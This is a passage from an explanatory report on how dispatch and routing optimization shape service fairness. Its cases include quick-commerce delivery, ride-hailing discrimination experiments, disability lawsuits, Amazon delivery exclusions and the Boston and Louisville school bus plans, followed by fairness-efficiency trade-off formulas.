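In India the dispute has centered on a promise by Blinkit and its rivals to deliver groceries in about ten minutes from small warehouses near customers' homes. Delivery workers' unions called strikes in late December 2025 and demanded an end to ten-minute delivery. Deepinder Goyal, then chief executive of Blinkit's parent company, replied that the speed came from nearby stores and quick packing. He said couriers saw no countdown and rode just under 2 kilometers in about 8 minutes, or roughly 15 kilometers an hour.

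China's standard allows the same average speed. But an average that includes stops can be low even when the courier rides fast between them, and a courier paid by the order has a reason to hurry even without a countdown.

In January 2026, after the labor minister intervened, Blinkit dropped the ten-minute claim from its main slogan. Withdrawing the public promise may make customers more patient, but it did not in itself change delivery times, which depend on where the stores are, how quickly staff pack the orders, and how the software assigns couriers.

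## Passengers and neighborhoods that get worse service

Blinkit's fast deliveries reach only customers who live near one of its warehouses. A ride-hailing passenger's wait also depends on distance, in this case to the nearest available car, but cars move, and software influences where they wait for requests. If the software sends cars where past demand was high, a neighborhood that starts with few cars can end up with even fewer. Passengers there wait longer and some stop requesting rides, so the next month's records show less demand.

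### When records understate demand

This loop can begin before anyone gives up. Suppose half the days in a district are busy, and riders want 28 trips an hour on busy days and 12 on quiet days, for an average of 20. Each month, the software sends enough cars to serve the average number of trips it recorded the month before.

| Month | Trips per hour the cars can serve | Recorded on quiet days | Recorded on busy days | Average recorded |
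|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 20 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 4 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 12.5 |

Cars can make fewer trips than they have room for but never more, so every error lowers the plan. It shrinks toward 12 trips an hour although riders still want 20. If disappointed riders also stop requesting rides on quiet days, the plan shrinks further. Completed trips are the wrong measure of demand here, even for a company that only wants more trips.

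Ride-hailing companies also record requests that no driver serves, and counting those would stop the decline in the example. But a rider who sees a 20-minute estimate and closes the app makes no request, and someone who has deleted the app leaves no data at all.

A forecaster can also correct for missing trips statistically. *Estimating Latent Demand of Shared Mobility through Censored Gaussian Processes* (2020) treats the number of trips as a minimum whenever supply may have run short. In the simplest version of this idea, the forecast for an hour is a bell curve with mean *f* and standard deviation σ. If cars were plentiful and riders took *y* trips, the fitting procedure favors forecasts close to *y*. If the cars ran out, it uses the probability that true demand was at least *y*:

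P(demand ≥ y) = 1 − Φ((y − f) / σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. A forecast well above *y* then counts as a good fit. The method needs to know when supply ran short, and it can't recover riders who gave up months ago.

A study of the whole loop would have to show that poor service hides demand, that it reduces later requests, and that the software responds by sending fewer vehicles. Research on shared scooters and bikes supports the first step. *Estimating Real Demand Using a Flipped Queueing Model* (2025) found that more demand for e-scooters in Berlin tended to go unrecorded where recorded demand was lower. Shortages in the evening peak were most common in moderately popular areas away from the center. *Estimating Censored Spatial-Temporal Demand with Applications to Shared Micromobility* (2023) also found many places with few vehicles, few trips and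 some hidden demand. Its demand estimates for those places were still far below those for busy areas, so poor service explained only part of the difference in trips. The paper says more reliable availability might increase use, but it didn't test this.

An experiment could test whether sending fewer cars to a district reduces requests there, which then leads the software to send even fewer. A company could pick some poorly served districts at random, keep extra cars there for several months and then let the software assign cars again. If those districts kept getting more requests and more cars than similar ones, the feedback loop would be real. No published study appears to have done this for ride-hailing.

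### Experiments on race and ride-hailing

Waits differ between neighborhoods. *HCRide* (2025), which draws on more than a million orders in Shenzhen, found that waits differed widely among 491 regions, for instance between the business district and the suburbs. American findings on race are mixed. *Does ridesourcing respond to unplanned rail disruptions?* (2022) cites studies that found longer waits in communities of color in Chicago, and at night in Seattle, but no significant link between waits and race or income in Atlanta. None of these comparisons shows whether drivers avoided an area, the software sent cars elsewhere, or the area was far from where most trips end.

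Field experiments avoid this problem by keeping the route the same and changing the passenger. *Potential Biases of Ride-Sharing Drivers*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes two, in Seattle and Boston. In Seattle, Black and white research assistants ordered rides, and the Black passengers waited up to 35 percent longer. The Boston experiment isolates the cause better. In *Racial discrimination in transportation network companies*, Ge, Knittel and colleagues (2020) sent passengers on nearly 1,000 Uber and Lyft rides over fixed routes. Each passenger chose at random between two accounts, one with a name common among Black Americans and the other with a name common among white Americans.

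Uber drivers saw the passenger's name only after accepting, and they were about twice as likely to cancel when the name sounded Black. The passenger accounts differed only in the name, so this difference almost certainly came from drivers. Lyft drivers saw the name before accepting, and it had no effect on their cancellations. But a Lyft driver could avoid a passenger by ignoring the request, and the passenger would notice only a slightly longer search.

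The extra cancellations in Boston did not make Uber waits measurably longer on average, but some passengers may still have waited several minutes more. Suppose cancellations rise from 5 to 10 percent of requests and each one adds 4 minutes. The average wait rises by only 12 seconds, which is hard to detect in 1,000 rides, but one more passenger in every 20 waits an extra 4 minutes.

*Using Information to Curb Racial Discrimination* (Knittel, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports the latest replication, a randomized trial of three versions of the driver's screen in Uber's app. With the standard version, drivers canceled more often on passengers whose names were more likely to belong to a Black person. Printing the passenger's rating in larger type eliminated this gap. Showing the name on the first screen had little effect on cancellations.

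The result for larger type suggests that drivers had been using names as a clue to how a passenger would behave, and did so less once they noticed the rating. The change is easy to make, but the ratings also come from drivers. If drivers rate Black passengers lower, a more prominent rating could lead them to turn down more of those passengers before seeing their names, and cancellation rates would not show this.

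Some drivers have spoken openly about discriminating against passengers. *The Roots of Bias on Uber* (2018) quotes one who decided to cancel on any group of Black men after a bad experience and a drop in rating. Other drivers in the discussion replied with accounts of good experiences. According to the paper, drivers faced few consequences for canceling.

Taxis may discriminate much more than ride-hailing apps. *Spatial, Social and Data Gaps in On-Demand Mobility Services* (2023) cites a 2018 audit by Anne Brown that put the gap in cancellations between Black and white riders at 73 percent for taxis and 4 percent for Uber and Lyft. An app can therefore reduce discrimination compared with taxis without eliminating it.

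Drivers' prejudice could also affect dispatch if match weights include the chance of completion, as DiDi's do. Suppose two riders compete for one car, each trip is worth $12, and drivers cancel on 5 percent of requests from the first rider's area and 10 percent from the second's. The matches score $11.40 and $10.80, so the first rider gets the car. This can happen without data on race if the forecast uses something associated with race, such as the pickup point. The field experiments did not test for this effect. A test would require the company's match scores from before any driver saw the request.

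### Riders with service animals

Blind passengers have complained for more than a decade that drivers refuse their guide dogs. The Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies* (2026) traces the litigation. The National Federation of the Blind sued Uber in 2014, and a 2016 settlement required the company to remind drivers of their duty, make it easier to complain, and dismiss drivers who knowingly refused a rider because of a service animal. When monitoring ended in 2020, the federation asked for an extension because refusals were still common. The court declined, finding that Uber was in "substantial compliance" and that discriminatory incidents had fallen, "albeit only slightly".

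A company can evidently carry out nearly everything in a settlement without changing much for passengers, because the settlement mostly specifies procedures. Refusals can also be hard to see in dispatch data, because they look like any other cancellation, and the trip counts as completed if a second driver takes the passenger.

The Justice Department sued Uber under the Americans with Disabilities Act on September 11, 2025. The suit accuses Uber of routinely refusing people with service animals or folding wheelchairs, charging them improper fees and failing to adjust its policies, according to the department's *United States v. Uber Technologies, Inc*. The National Federation of the Blind welcomed the suit in *United States Department of Justice Sues Uber for $125 Million*. FOX 2 Detroit's *Uber accused of denying service to people with disabilities, DOJ lawsuit claims* reports that Uber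 says it prohibits drivers from refusing service animals.

Uber asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that it is a technology company, not a transportation business, and isn't liable for what drivers do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected both arguments in its *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (March 5, 2026). The judge considered the complaint's account of 17 people's experiences enough to let the case proceed. She also held that, if the allegations are true, Uber controls its drivers closely enough to be liable for their conduct. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

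In November 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice brought a similar case against Lyft, seeking $53 million for passengers who had complained (*Justice Department Sues Lyft for Denying Rides to Passengers with Service Dogs*, 2026). Lyft had already settled a case over folding wheelchairs in 2020 for $82,000 in compensation and penalties. That is a small sum for a company its size, so it probably gave Lyft little financial reason to police ride refusals.

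Some of the alleged harm comes from the companies' own rules. Uber charges passengers who keep a car waiting, which makes sense as a way to keep cars moving, but someone who needs longer to board because of a disability can't hurry to avoid the charge. The department sued Uber over these fees in an earlier case. Under the settlement, Uber waives them for riders who certify that they need more time, and more than 65,000 users received compensation.

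The federation also describes new ways for riders to tell the companies that they travel with a service animal. Whether this helps depends on when the driver finds out. Early notice could spare a blind passenger a refusal at the curb, but it would also let drivers ignore the request without having to refuse.

### Wheelchair-accessible cars

People who can't leave their wheelchairs need a car with a ramp or lift, and few cars have one. Pickup distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of idle cars, so if one car in 25 is accessible and the nearest car of any kind is two minutes away, the nearest accessible one is about ten minutes away. If one request in 500 is for an accessible car, those eight extra minutes add only about one second to the average wait of all riders, so a company that watches the average has almost no reason to notice.

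The disability law doesn't require any company to buy accessible cars, but it does require reasonable changes to policies. *Order and Opinion*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a case in which three people who use electric wheelchairs relied on that requirement after Uber declined to offer accessible service in New Orleans and Jackson, Mississippi. The Congressional Research Service found three such cases that went to trial, and the companies won all of them. The courts concluded that none of the proposed changes was likely to produce a meaningful service, and that the benefits would not justify the cost. One court also rejected a trial-and-error approach because plaintiffs must make a concrete proposal, which is hard for people who don't have access to the company's data and can't run tests in its app.

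Local rules have done more to make accessible cars available. Court records show that Uber and Lyft offer them mostly where a city or state requires or rewards it, or where a partner helps pay. This is fairly good evidence that mandates get a service started, but it doesn't show how long passengers wait for a car once the service exists.

The form of the mandate matters too. A rule that New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission adopted in 2017 let companies choose between making a quarter of all their trips in accessible cars and meeting response-time targets for requests for those cars. The quota counts a trip whether or not the passenger uses a wheelchair, so a company could meet it with accessible cars that operate far from anyone who needs them. The quota would still put more accessible cars on the road. Response times better reflect what passengers care about, as long as the calculation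 includes requests that no car answered.

### Amazon's delivery areas

Amazon runs its own delivery fleet, and critics have accused it twice in ten years of giving Black neighborhoods worse service. In April 2016, David Ingold and Spencer Soper of Bloomberg compared census data with the areas where members of Prime, Amazon's paid subscription, could get same-day delivery. In six large cities, the service left out many mostly Black ZIP codes. In Boston, it reached the neighborhoods on every side of Roxbury but not Roxbury.

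Amazon replied that race played no part and that it considered factors such as distance from a warehouse and the number of Prime members nearby. That may be true, but counting members can create the same loop as counting trips, because people have less reason to join where the service is worse. After politicians objected, Amazon extended same-day delivery to Roxbury within weeks and soon announced it for the Bronx and Chicago's South Side, so it could evidently serve those areas, though perhaps at a higher cost.

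In the later case, customers could still order but got slower delivery. In June 2022, Amazon stopped sending its own trucks to two ZIP codes in Washington, D.C., and left those deliveries to outside carriers such as UPS and the Postal Service. Hadero (2024), in *Lawsuit*, describes both areas as predominantly Black. The D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8* says about 48,000 Prime members lived there. In 2021, more than 72 percent of their packages arrived within two days. By 2023, the share was 25 percent in one ZIP code and 24 percent in the other, while the citywide share had risen to more than 74 percent.

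Insurance Journal (2024) reports that Amazon said it made the change to protect its drivers. A company has good reason to give drivers' safety more weight than fast delivery. But other carriers' workers still had to make the trips, so if the danger was real, the exclusion moved at least some of it to them.

The city's attorney general accepted that Amazon could make operational changes to protect its workers, but alleged that it hid the exclusion, kept charging full price and told customers who complained that the delays were not deliberate. The case settled on October 1, 2026, without a ruling on those claims. According to the attorney general's announcement, reproduced by Prince Of Petworth (2026) in *DC AG*, Amazon will refund $7.25 million in membership fees and pay $1 million in penalties. Spread over 48,000 members, the refunds come to about $151 each, slightly more than one year's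 fee.

Amazon had already ended the exclusion in April. The settlement doesn't forbid new exclusions but includes safeguards to make sure customers know about them. In March, a judge dismissed a separate federal suit over slow Prime deliveries because the customers had not shown that Amazon promised frequent two-day delivery, although they could amend their complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Defeats Prime Two-Day Delivery Deception Consumer Suit* (2026). Consumer law of this kind can make a company disclose unequal service without obliging it to provide equal service.

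### What equal service could mean

The Amazon disputes involve different ideas of equality. In 2016, critics wanted equal coverage, and Amazon could satisfy them by adding ZIP codes to a map. In Washington, the two ZIP codes stayed on the map, and the objection was to how long packages took to arrive.

Coverage can also mean the same number of vehicles per resident, which conflicts with equal waits when one area is more densely populated than another. Suppose a city's center covers 4 square kilometers and its outskirts cover 36, each has 10,000 residents, and the company has 50 idle cars to divide between them. The average pickup time in minutes is 5 times the square root of the number of square kilometers per idle car.

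| Rule | Cars in center | Cars in outskirts | Wait in center | Wait in outskirts | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of cars per resident | 25 | 25 | 2.0 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| Equal waits | 5 | 45 | 4.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| No area's average above 5 minutes | 14 | 36 | 2.7 minutes | 5.0 minutes | 3.8 minutes |

If both areas have the same number of cars per resident, people on the outskirts wait three times as long as people in the center. Equalizing waits requires nine times as many cars per resident on the outskirts as in the center. This shortens waits on the outskirts by a minute and a half but more than doubles them in the center. People in either area could reasonably object to the arrangement that makes them wait longer.

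The last column assumes that the same number of requests come from each area. In that case the guaranteed minimum has the lowest average wait of the three, so protecting the worst-served area doesn't have to make the fleet less efficient. The result would change if the outskirts had very few riders, as in plan A and plan B, or if the guarantee were much stricter.

Counting cars per request instead of per resident would bring back the demand loop, because an area where people had stopped requesting rides would qualify for fewer cars. Riders may be making a narrower comparison. *HCRide* reports that passengers in China particularly want waits similar to those of other people nearby at the same time. A fleet could fully meet that preference even if everyone in a suburb waited 25 minutes.

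A guarantee also has to count refused requests, since the company could otherwise meet it by turning away riders far from any car. Counting refusals still misses people who have stopped requesting rides. A city could measure the service they would get by sending test requests from randomly chosen addresses, much as the researchers in Boston sent requests under different names.

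## School bus routing in Boston and Louisville

Boston and Louisville, Kentucky, both used optimization software to run fewer school buses. Boston dropped part of its plan before it took effect, and Louisville's plan broke down on the first day of school. Most of the fleets described so far belong to companies, so one could argue that the software did what its owners wanted and failed only other people. That argument is harder to make about school buses, because a public school district makes no profit from them.

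### Boston's bus routes

Staff in Boston used to plan routes by hand for 125 public schools and more than 80 private and charter schools. In 2016 the district held a national competition to find a better method, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. According to The 74, the team's software did in 30 minutes what had taken ten employees 3,000 hours.

Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe how it works:

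1. The software assigns students to stops within walking distance of home. It uses as few stops as possible, because stopping takes time even if only one child gets on.
2. For each school, it links the stops into bus trips. It produces several versions, some with fewer buses and others with shorter rides.
3. It picks one version for every school at once, so that as many buses as possible can serve one school and then another.
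4. It gives each bus a full schedule, planning the morning and afternoon together.

The third step matters because the cheapest routes for one school can raise the district's total cost. Suppose a school that starts at 8:30 needs either four buses on 50-minute trips or five on 40-minute trips. Five buses finish at another school at 7:30 and take 15 minutes to reach the first stop, which leaves them 45 minutes. They can make the 40-minute trips but not the 50-minute ones, so the five-bus version adds no buses to the fleet, while the four-bus version adds four. In the researchers' tests, choosing jointly between two versions per school improved results by 20 percent over choosing the best version for each school separately.

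The software found routes for Boston that needed 530 buses instead of 650, a cut of 18 percent that would save an estimated $10 million to $15 million. To make the change easier, the district removed only 50 buses in the first year and saved almost $5 million. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* puts the 50-bus cut at 7 percent of the fleet. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes, although some children's rides may have become longer. After two years, the district was still using around 620 buses, according to The 74.

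### New start times for every school

A bus can serve several schools each morning only if they start at different times. Under a 1990 policy, Boston's schools started at 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, and each group was supposed to move to a different time every five years. The rotation would have spread the inconvenient hours among the schools, but the city never enforced it, and most schools kept their 1990 times.

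Bertsimas and colleagues found that elementary schools started later in wealthier neighborhoods, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time. Economically disadvantaged high school students tended to start earlier than others. Early starts are bad for teenagers because puberty shifts their body clocks and keeps them from falling asleep early. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that their schools start no earlier than 8:30 a.m.

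The researchers built a second model to choose all the start times together. With 125 schools and three possible times, the number of combinations has 60 digits, so the software can't plan routes for each one. It uses a proxy for transportation cost instead:

Σ c(S, t, S′, t′)

Here c is the cost of pairing school S, starting at time t, with school S′, starting at t′. It is low when one bus can serve both with little idle time or empty driving. A district can weigh this sum against other goals, such as later starts for teenagers. The software picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. When the researchers looked for times that saved buses, they found a schedule that needed only 450.

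Saving buses conflicts with starting high school later so that teenagers can sleep. Suppose a district runs 100 bus trips for each of three start times, reusing the same 100 buses. If it moves 40 high school trips from 7:30 to 8:30, it has 140 trips at 8:30 and needs 140 buses. To get back to 100 buses, it has to move 40 other trips to 7:30, probably those for younger children.

In December 2017, the Boston School Committee unanimously approved a reform that put student health first. The district used a model to propose new start times for all 125 schools.

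### Why Boston shelved the start times

K-12 Dive reports that parent groups objected and the district tabled the new times but kept working with the MIT team on routing. In other districts that have proposed such changes, parents have worried about after-school activities, transportation and meal times.

Boston's plan took health and fairness into account but seems to have given little weight to disruption. The researchers did consider parents' wishes, using a survey to score how well each set of start times matched them. They found that even a slight improvement in the score required many more buses, and that parents at the same school often disagreed. But a parent's preferred start time is a poor measure of how much a change would disrupt the family. Someone might prefer 8:30 in principle but have a job and a babysitter arranged around 7:30. A plan with new hours for every school can't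 have put much weight on keeping such arrangements. By those parents' standard, this was misweighting, or a scope error if the objective ignored disruption entirely.

Dropping the plan also had drawbacks, because it kept the old start times, including the early ones for disadvantaged teenagers. Survey response rates were lower at schools with more disadvantaged students, and those students' parents may also have had less influence on the decision to shelve the plan.

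Bertsimas told K-12 Dive that it is "hard to see the big picture" when a change hurts your own children. That's true, but the big picture here is a total, and a total doesn't show how much any one family loses. In their 2019 paper, Bertsimas and colleagues write that their approach is still central to the city's policy and that the start times are under review at the request of parent groups.

### Louisville's driver shortage

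The Boston project led to new school transportation software from Dynamic Ideas, a company Bertsimas had started, according to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*. Louisville's school district, Jefferson County Public Schools, hired the firm, then operating as AlphaRoute, in 2021. John Hanlon, who had run operations for Boston's schools, was AlphaRoute's chief executive by 2024.

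*An Assessment of the Transportation Program*, an audit the district commissioned from Prismatic Services, gives the fullest account of what followed. Louisville ended the 2022–23 school year with 731 bus routes. A new policy that gave families more choice of schools would add an estimated 100 to 125 more, but staff expected to have only about 550 drivers.

AlphaRoute's plan for Louisville used 567 buses, 22 percent fewer than the year before. Boston had removed 7 percent of its buses in its first year, although its software had found a way to remove 18 percent. To save buses, Louisville moved from two main start times to three, and most buses made three or more runs each morning. Most morning runs no longer matched the afternoon ones, so children could have a different bus and driver on the way home.

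### The first day of school

On August 9, 2023, some children got home at almost 10 p.m., WDRB (2023) reports. The district then canceled school for a week, according to WDRB. GPS records show that 68 percent of morning bus arrivals came after the bell, and that lateness grew as the morning went on:

| Main start time | Arrivals after the bell |
|---|---|
| 7:40 | 45% |
| 8:40 | 74% |
| 9:40 | 82% |

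Some of these may be false alarms, because the district hadn't set up the GPS boundaries around schools properly. But the pattern is what one would expect when buses carry delays from one run into the next. In the afternoon, 16 percent of arrivals were more than 45 minutes after dismissal.

### What was wrong with the objective

District officials first blamed the plan's steep learning curve, as Schreiner, Lovan and Loller (2023) report in *Kentucky school district's bus route meltdown draws public outrage, calls for change*. Prismatic Services found many other problems, only some of which concern the objective.

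The district had asked AlphaRoute to increase efficiency so that middle and high schools could start later, buses would be less crowded and rides would be shorter. In its notes, AlphaRoute translated this into reducing the number of buses and moving certain schools to different times. The auditors say that this ignored crowding and long rides, which is a little unfair because AlphaRoute also noted limits of 60 middle school or 55 high school students per bus, fewer than the 66 the district allowed. It also limited rides to 70 minutes, or 90 for students at magnet schools, which draw from a wider area.

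A limit on ride time is weaker than a goal of making rides shorter, though. Software that minimizes buses gains nothing by shortening a 65-minute ride, and it will stretch the ride to 70 minutes if that saves a bus. Waits after school had a similar problem. The district let buses arrive up to 40 minutes after dismissal. Some staff said they had meant this as an exception, but the plan used it widely. A bus that came half an hour after dismissal could therefore be on time under the plan, while school staff had to stay and supervise the children. Dispatch software could likewise make couriers' minimum rest their usual rest.

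The number of buses was also a poor measure of overall efficiency. Total mileage in December 2023 was 45 percent higher than a year earlier, although the fleet was smaller. More driving can be worthwhile if it reduces the number of drivers needed, but some drivers were working as much as 12 hours a day, which could worsen the driver shortage if it led them to quit.

A shortage of drivers was enough to make reducing the number of buses the district's main goal, even though the district had no profit to gain.

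### Wrong times and missing students

Other problems came from bad data. AlphaRoute asked the district how long each step of a bus run takes, then used much shorter times:

| Time allowed | District's answer | AlphaRoute's figure |
|---|---|---|
| For each stop | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| For each student getting on or off | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Between arrival and the morning bell | 15 to 20 minutes | 5 minutes |

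For a bus that picks up 48 students at 12 stops, stopping and boarding take 20 minutes by the district's figures and 10 by AlphaRoute's. If the district was right, the bus would be 20 minutes behind after two such runs. But the district had put question marks after its answers, so it may not have known the true times either. Using times that are too short isn't a specification failure, because the same objective with realistic times would have produced a plan with more buses or fewer runs per bus.

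Another data problem was that the district planned for all 62,702 students entitled to a bus, which wasted seats. Drivers counted only about 51,100 riders in December 2023. Anne Arundel County in Maryland has about 64,100 eligible students and needs only 519 buses, partly because it assigns some buses more students than they have seats, knowing that some won't ride. The two districts aren't fully comparable, but the Maryland example suggests that a fleet as small as Louisville's could have worked with better data and planning.

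The plan also contained plain mistakes. It left out most of two schools and about 1,500 students whom the district had allowed to stay at their old schools. It sometimes treated a daycare center as a child's home, so the child was expected to walk there from a bus stop. Some routes lacked equipment that students with disabilities were legally entitled to.

AlphaRoute blamed about 5,000 stops that the district had added after receiving the routes, in some cases without updating the travel times. Prismatic Services replied that many of the additions repaired gaps in the original plan. Its estimates for the different repairs add up to 5,018 stops, close to the 5,026 added. The estimates are probably too high, because they allow two new stops for each of the 1,500 missing students, and some students could have shared stops. Both sides could still be right that the district needed many of the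 stops and that adding them without recalculating the schedule made buses late.

### Poor preparation and ignored warnings

The auditors say that the district expected the first routes in March but received the final ones on July 17, 23 days before school began. An AlphaRoute representative told the auditors that the July routes were meant to be only about 80 percent complete. Hanlon disputes some of the audit's findings, including its timeline (Louisville Public Media, 2024). AlphaRoute also sent the school board a 16-page rebuttal (Louisville Public Media, *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board*, 2024). The district accepted nearly all the recommendations but objected to how the auditors had presented them (Louisville Public Media, *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit*, 2024).

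The district had mostly kept its own transportation department out of the planning. Once the department's route coordinators saw the problems, they worked 35 days in a row to fix them. Drivers received more than 30 pages of directions instead of the usual 12 or so, and the directions didn't include the route from the bus yard to the first stop.

Boston parents could judge their plan before it took effect because any family can compare a start time with its own schedule. Louisville's board also approved its start times publicly in March 2023, but the worst problems were in the bus routes, which didn't exist yet. In the auditors' survey, 59 percent of responding principals said their teams first saw the routes in August, and 77 percent had major concerns when they first saw them.

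Most of the Louisville principals who had concerns told someone. Several days before school began, district leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. When one school pointed out that some buses would arrive over an hour after dismissal, the central office essentially replied, "let's see what happens on the first day of school". Boston's parents had objected while their district could still keep the old start times, but by August, Louisville's principals had little time and no power to stop the plan.

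### Bus service in Louisville since 2023

In March 2024, Louisville's school board delayed a vote on ending bus service for thousands of students, WDRB reports. Board member James Craig told WHAS11 that the district didn't have enough staff to transport every student who wanted a ride. Cutting riders can make a fleet more punctual while leaving some families with no bus, a loss that average lateness would not measure. Prismatic Services had warned that denying buses to magnet students would be inequitable.

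The district still had smaller problems in August 2026. A new bus-tracking app confused some parents on the first day of school, according to Essex in *JCPS parents face first-day frustrations with new bus tracking app*. Later that month, the district blamed a mapping error for moving a sixth grader's stop to an unsafe road. It moved the stop back to her family's driveway within a day of the first news report, according to Schanie in *JCPS blames mapping error for moving 6th grader's bus stop to unsafe road*.

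## Adding fairness to the objective and what it costs

Louisville's cap on bus rides is one of several ways to build fairness into an objective. They differ in whom they help and how much they reduce total efficiency.

In the earlier example, the 90 central riders wait 3 minutes under plan A and the 10 outlying riders wait 25, for an average of 5.2 minutes. Under plan B, the central riders wait 5 minutes and the outlying riders wait 10, for an average of 5.5.

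### Penalties, limits and the longest wait

An operator can add a weighted fairness term to the objective:

minimize (mean wait + λ · spread of waits)

Here λ sets the weight given to evenness. If the spread is measured by the standard deviation, it is 6.6 minutes for plan A and 1.5 minutes for plan B, and the software picks plan B whenever λ is above about 0.06. The right value of λ can't be derived mathematically, so someone has to choose it.

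Squaring the waits before adding them up has a similar effect, because a 25-minute wait then counts 69 times as much as a 3-minute one. The squared waits total 7,060 for plan A and 3,250 for plan B, so the software picks plan B. The mean wait rises by 0.3 minutes, or about 6 percent.

A guaranteed minimum level of service works as a constraint:

minimize mean wait, subject to: no group waits more than *M* minutes

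With *M* at 15, only plan B qualifies. With *M* at 30, both plans qualify, and the software goes back to plan A. With *M* at 9, neither qualifies, and the operator has to add cars or turn riders away. Outsiders can easily check whether a limit is met, but the software may run right up to it, as it did with ride times in Louisville.

The operator could also minimize the longest wait. Researchers call this max-min fairness, because they usually state it as maximizing the smallest benefit. This objective also favors plan B, but it would rank a plan in which all 100 riders wait 9.9 minutes even higher. That plan would shorten the wait by six seconds for each of the ten outlying riders and lengthen it by almost five minutes for each of the other 90.

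Kumar, Shah and colleagues (2025) propose a max-min measure for shared rides in *FairVizARD*. For every pair of zones, they divide the requests served from one to the other by the requests made, and take the lowest result as the system's score. This would expose a poorly served district that a citywide average hides. But if a pair of zones has only one request all day and no car takes it, the score is zero however well the fleet serves everyone else.

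### From the sum to the worst-off in one formula

A single formula covers both extremes and everything between them. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, study a family of objectives known as alpha-fairness. (Bertsimas later worked on Boston's school buses.) If party *j* gets a benefit uⱼ, the planner maximizes

Σ uⱼ^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

or, when α is 1, the sum of the logarithms of the benefits. At α = 0 this is the plain total. As α grows, a gain to someone who has little counts for more compared with the same gain to someone who has a lot, and in the limit only the worst-off party matters.

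The case α = 1 is called proportional fairness. If the planner moves from that allocation to any other, the parties' percentage gains and losses add up to zero or less.

Suppose a city runs one shuttle in the north and one in the south, each with room for 120 passengers a day. One group travels only within the north and another only within the south. A third group crosses the city, so each of its passengers takes a seat on both shuttles.

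| α | North trips | South trips | Cross-city trips | Total | Loss compared with α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (total) | 120 | 120 | 0 | 240 | None |
| 0.5 | 96 | 96 | 24 | 216 | 10% |
| 1 (proportional) | 80 | 80 | 40 | 200 | 17% |
| No limit (worst-off) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 | 25% |

Maximizing the total leaves the cross-city group with nothing, because each of its trips takes two seats. Moving from the proportional row to the top row would give each local group 50 percent more trips and the cross-city group 100 percent fewer, so the percentage changes add up to zero.

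The formula treats larger numbers as better, so waits must first be converted into benefits. Bertsimas and colleagues do this by subtracting the burden of waiting from the value of the service. If a ride is worth 30 minutes of waiting, riders get benefits of 27 and 5 under plan A, and of 25 and 20 under plan B. An α of 0.25 is then enough to make plan B win.

### The price of fairness

The last column of the shuttle table is the price of fairness, defined as

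(highest possible total − total under the fair plan) / highest possible total

Bertsimas and colleagues prove an upper limit on it. Suppose there are *n* parties, each of which could get the same maximum benefit if the planner served it alone. Suppose also that the planner can mix any two feasible plans. Then the price of fairness is at most

1 − min over x from 1 to n of [ (x^(1 + 1/α) + n − x) / (x^(1 + 1/α) + (n − x) · x) ]

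For proportional fairness this simplifies to 1 − (2√n − 1) / n, and for max-min fairness to 1 − 4n / (n + 1)². The limits rise quickly with the number of parties:

| Parties | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 9% | 11% |
| 3 | 13% | 18% | 25% |
| 10 | 34% | 47% | 67% |
| 100 | 64% | 81% | 96% |

The efficiency loss in the shuttle example equals the max-min limit for three parties because one group uses more of the shared resource for the same benefit, as riders in remote places do. The limit rises with the number of parties, so a planner who treats a city as two districts can promise a fairly small loss, but one who treats every rider as a separate party can promise almost nothing. These limits describe worst cases, so the actual loss may still be small.

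*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) lowers some of the earlier limits on the price of fairness. For two parties under proportional fairness, the maximum is 6.7 percent, down from the earlier limit of 8.6 percent. The paper also finds that when parties' maximum benefits differ, the price can be highest if one party could gain a great deal and all the others very little.

The efficiency lost by adding fairness also depends on what the planner measures. Plan B raises the mean wait by 5.8 percent compared with plan A. If a ride is worth 30 minutes of waiting, plan B lowers riders' total benefit by only 1.2 percent, and if it is worth an hour, by about 0.5 percent. A company or a researcher could therefore make the loss look ten times smaller just by switching measures.

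### Equalizing drivers' income over weeks

The same software matches drivers with passengers over and over, so it doesn't have to make every match fair. If a driver has a bad Monday, it can make up for it later in the week. Sühr, Biega and colleagues (*Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets*, 2019) tested this idea on a month of records from a taxi company in a large Asian city, covering 1,462 drivers and 231,268 trips.

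The company always sent the nearest free taxi. Under that rule, the lower-earning half of drivers received 28 percent of all income, and the top fifth received 40 percent. The researchers' proxy for income was the kilometers a driver drove with passengers minus the kilometers driven to pick them up.

They first tried giving the driver who had earned least so far the first choice of trips. They then tried matching all waiting passengers and free drivers together, by minimizing

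λ · (drivers' shortfalls from the top earner) + (1 − λ) · (pickup distances)

The next table compares the results with those of the nearest-taxi rule. The inequality figures refer to drivers' total income over the month.

| Rule | Drivers' total income | Inequality | Total pickup distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest earner chooses first | −41% | −99.6% | +190% |
| Joint matching, λ = 0 | +1.0% | +1.6% | −4.6% |
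| Joint matching, λ = 0.5 | +1.0% | −2.5% | −4.3% |
| Joint matching, λ = 1 | +0.3% | −13.1% | −1.3% |

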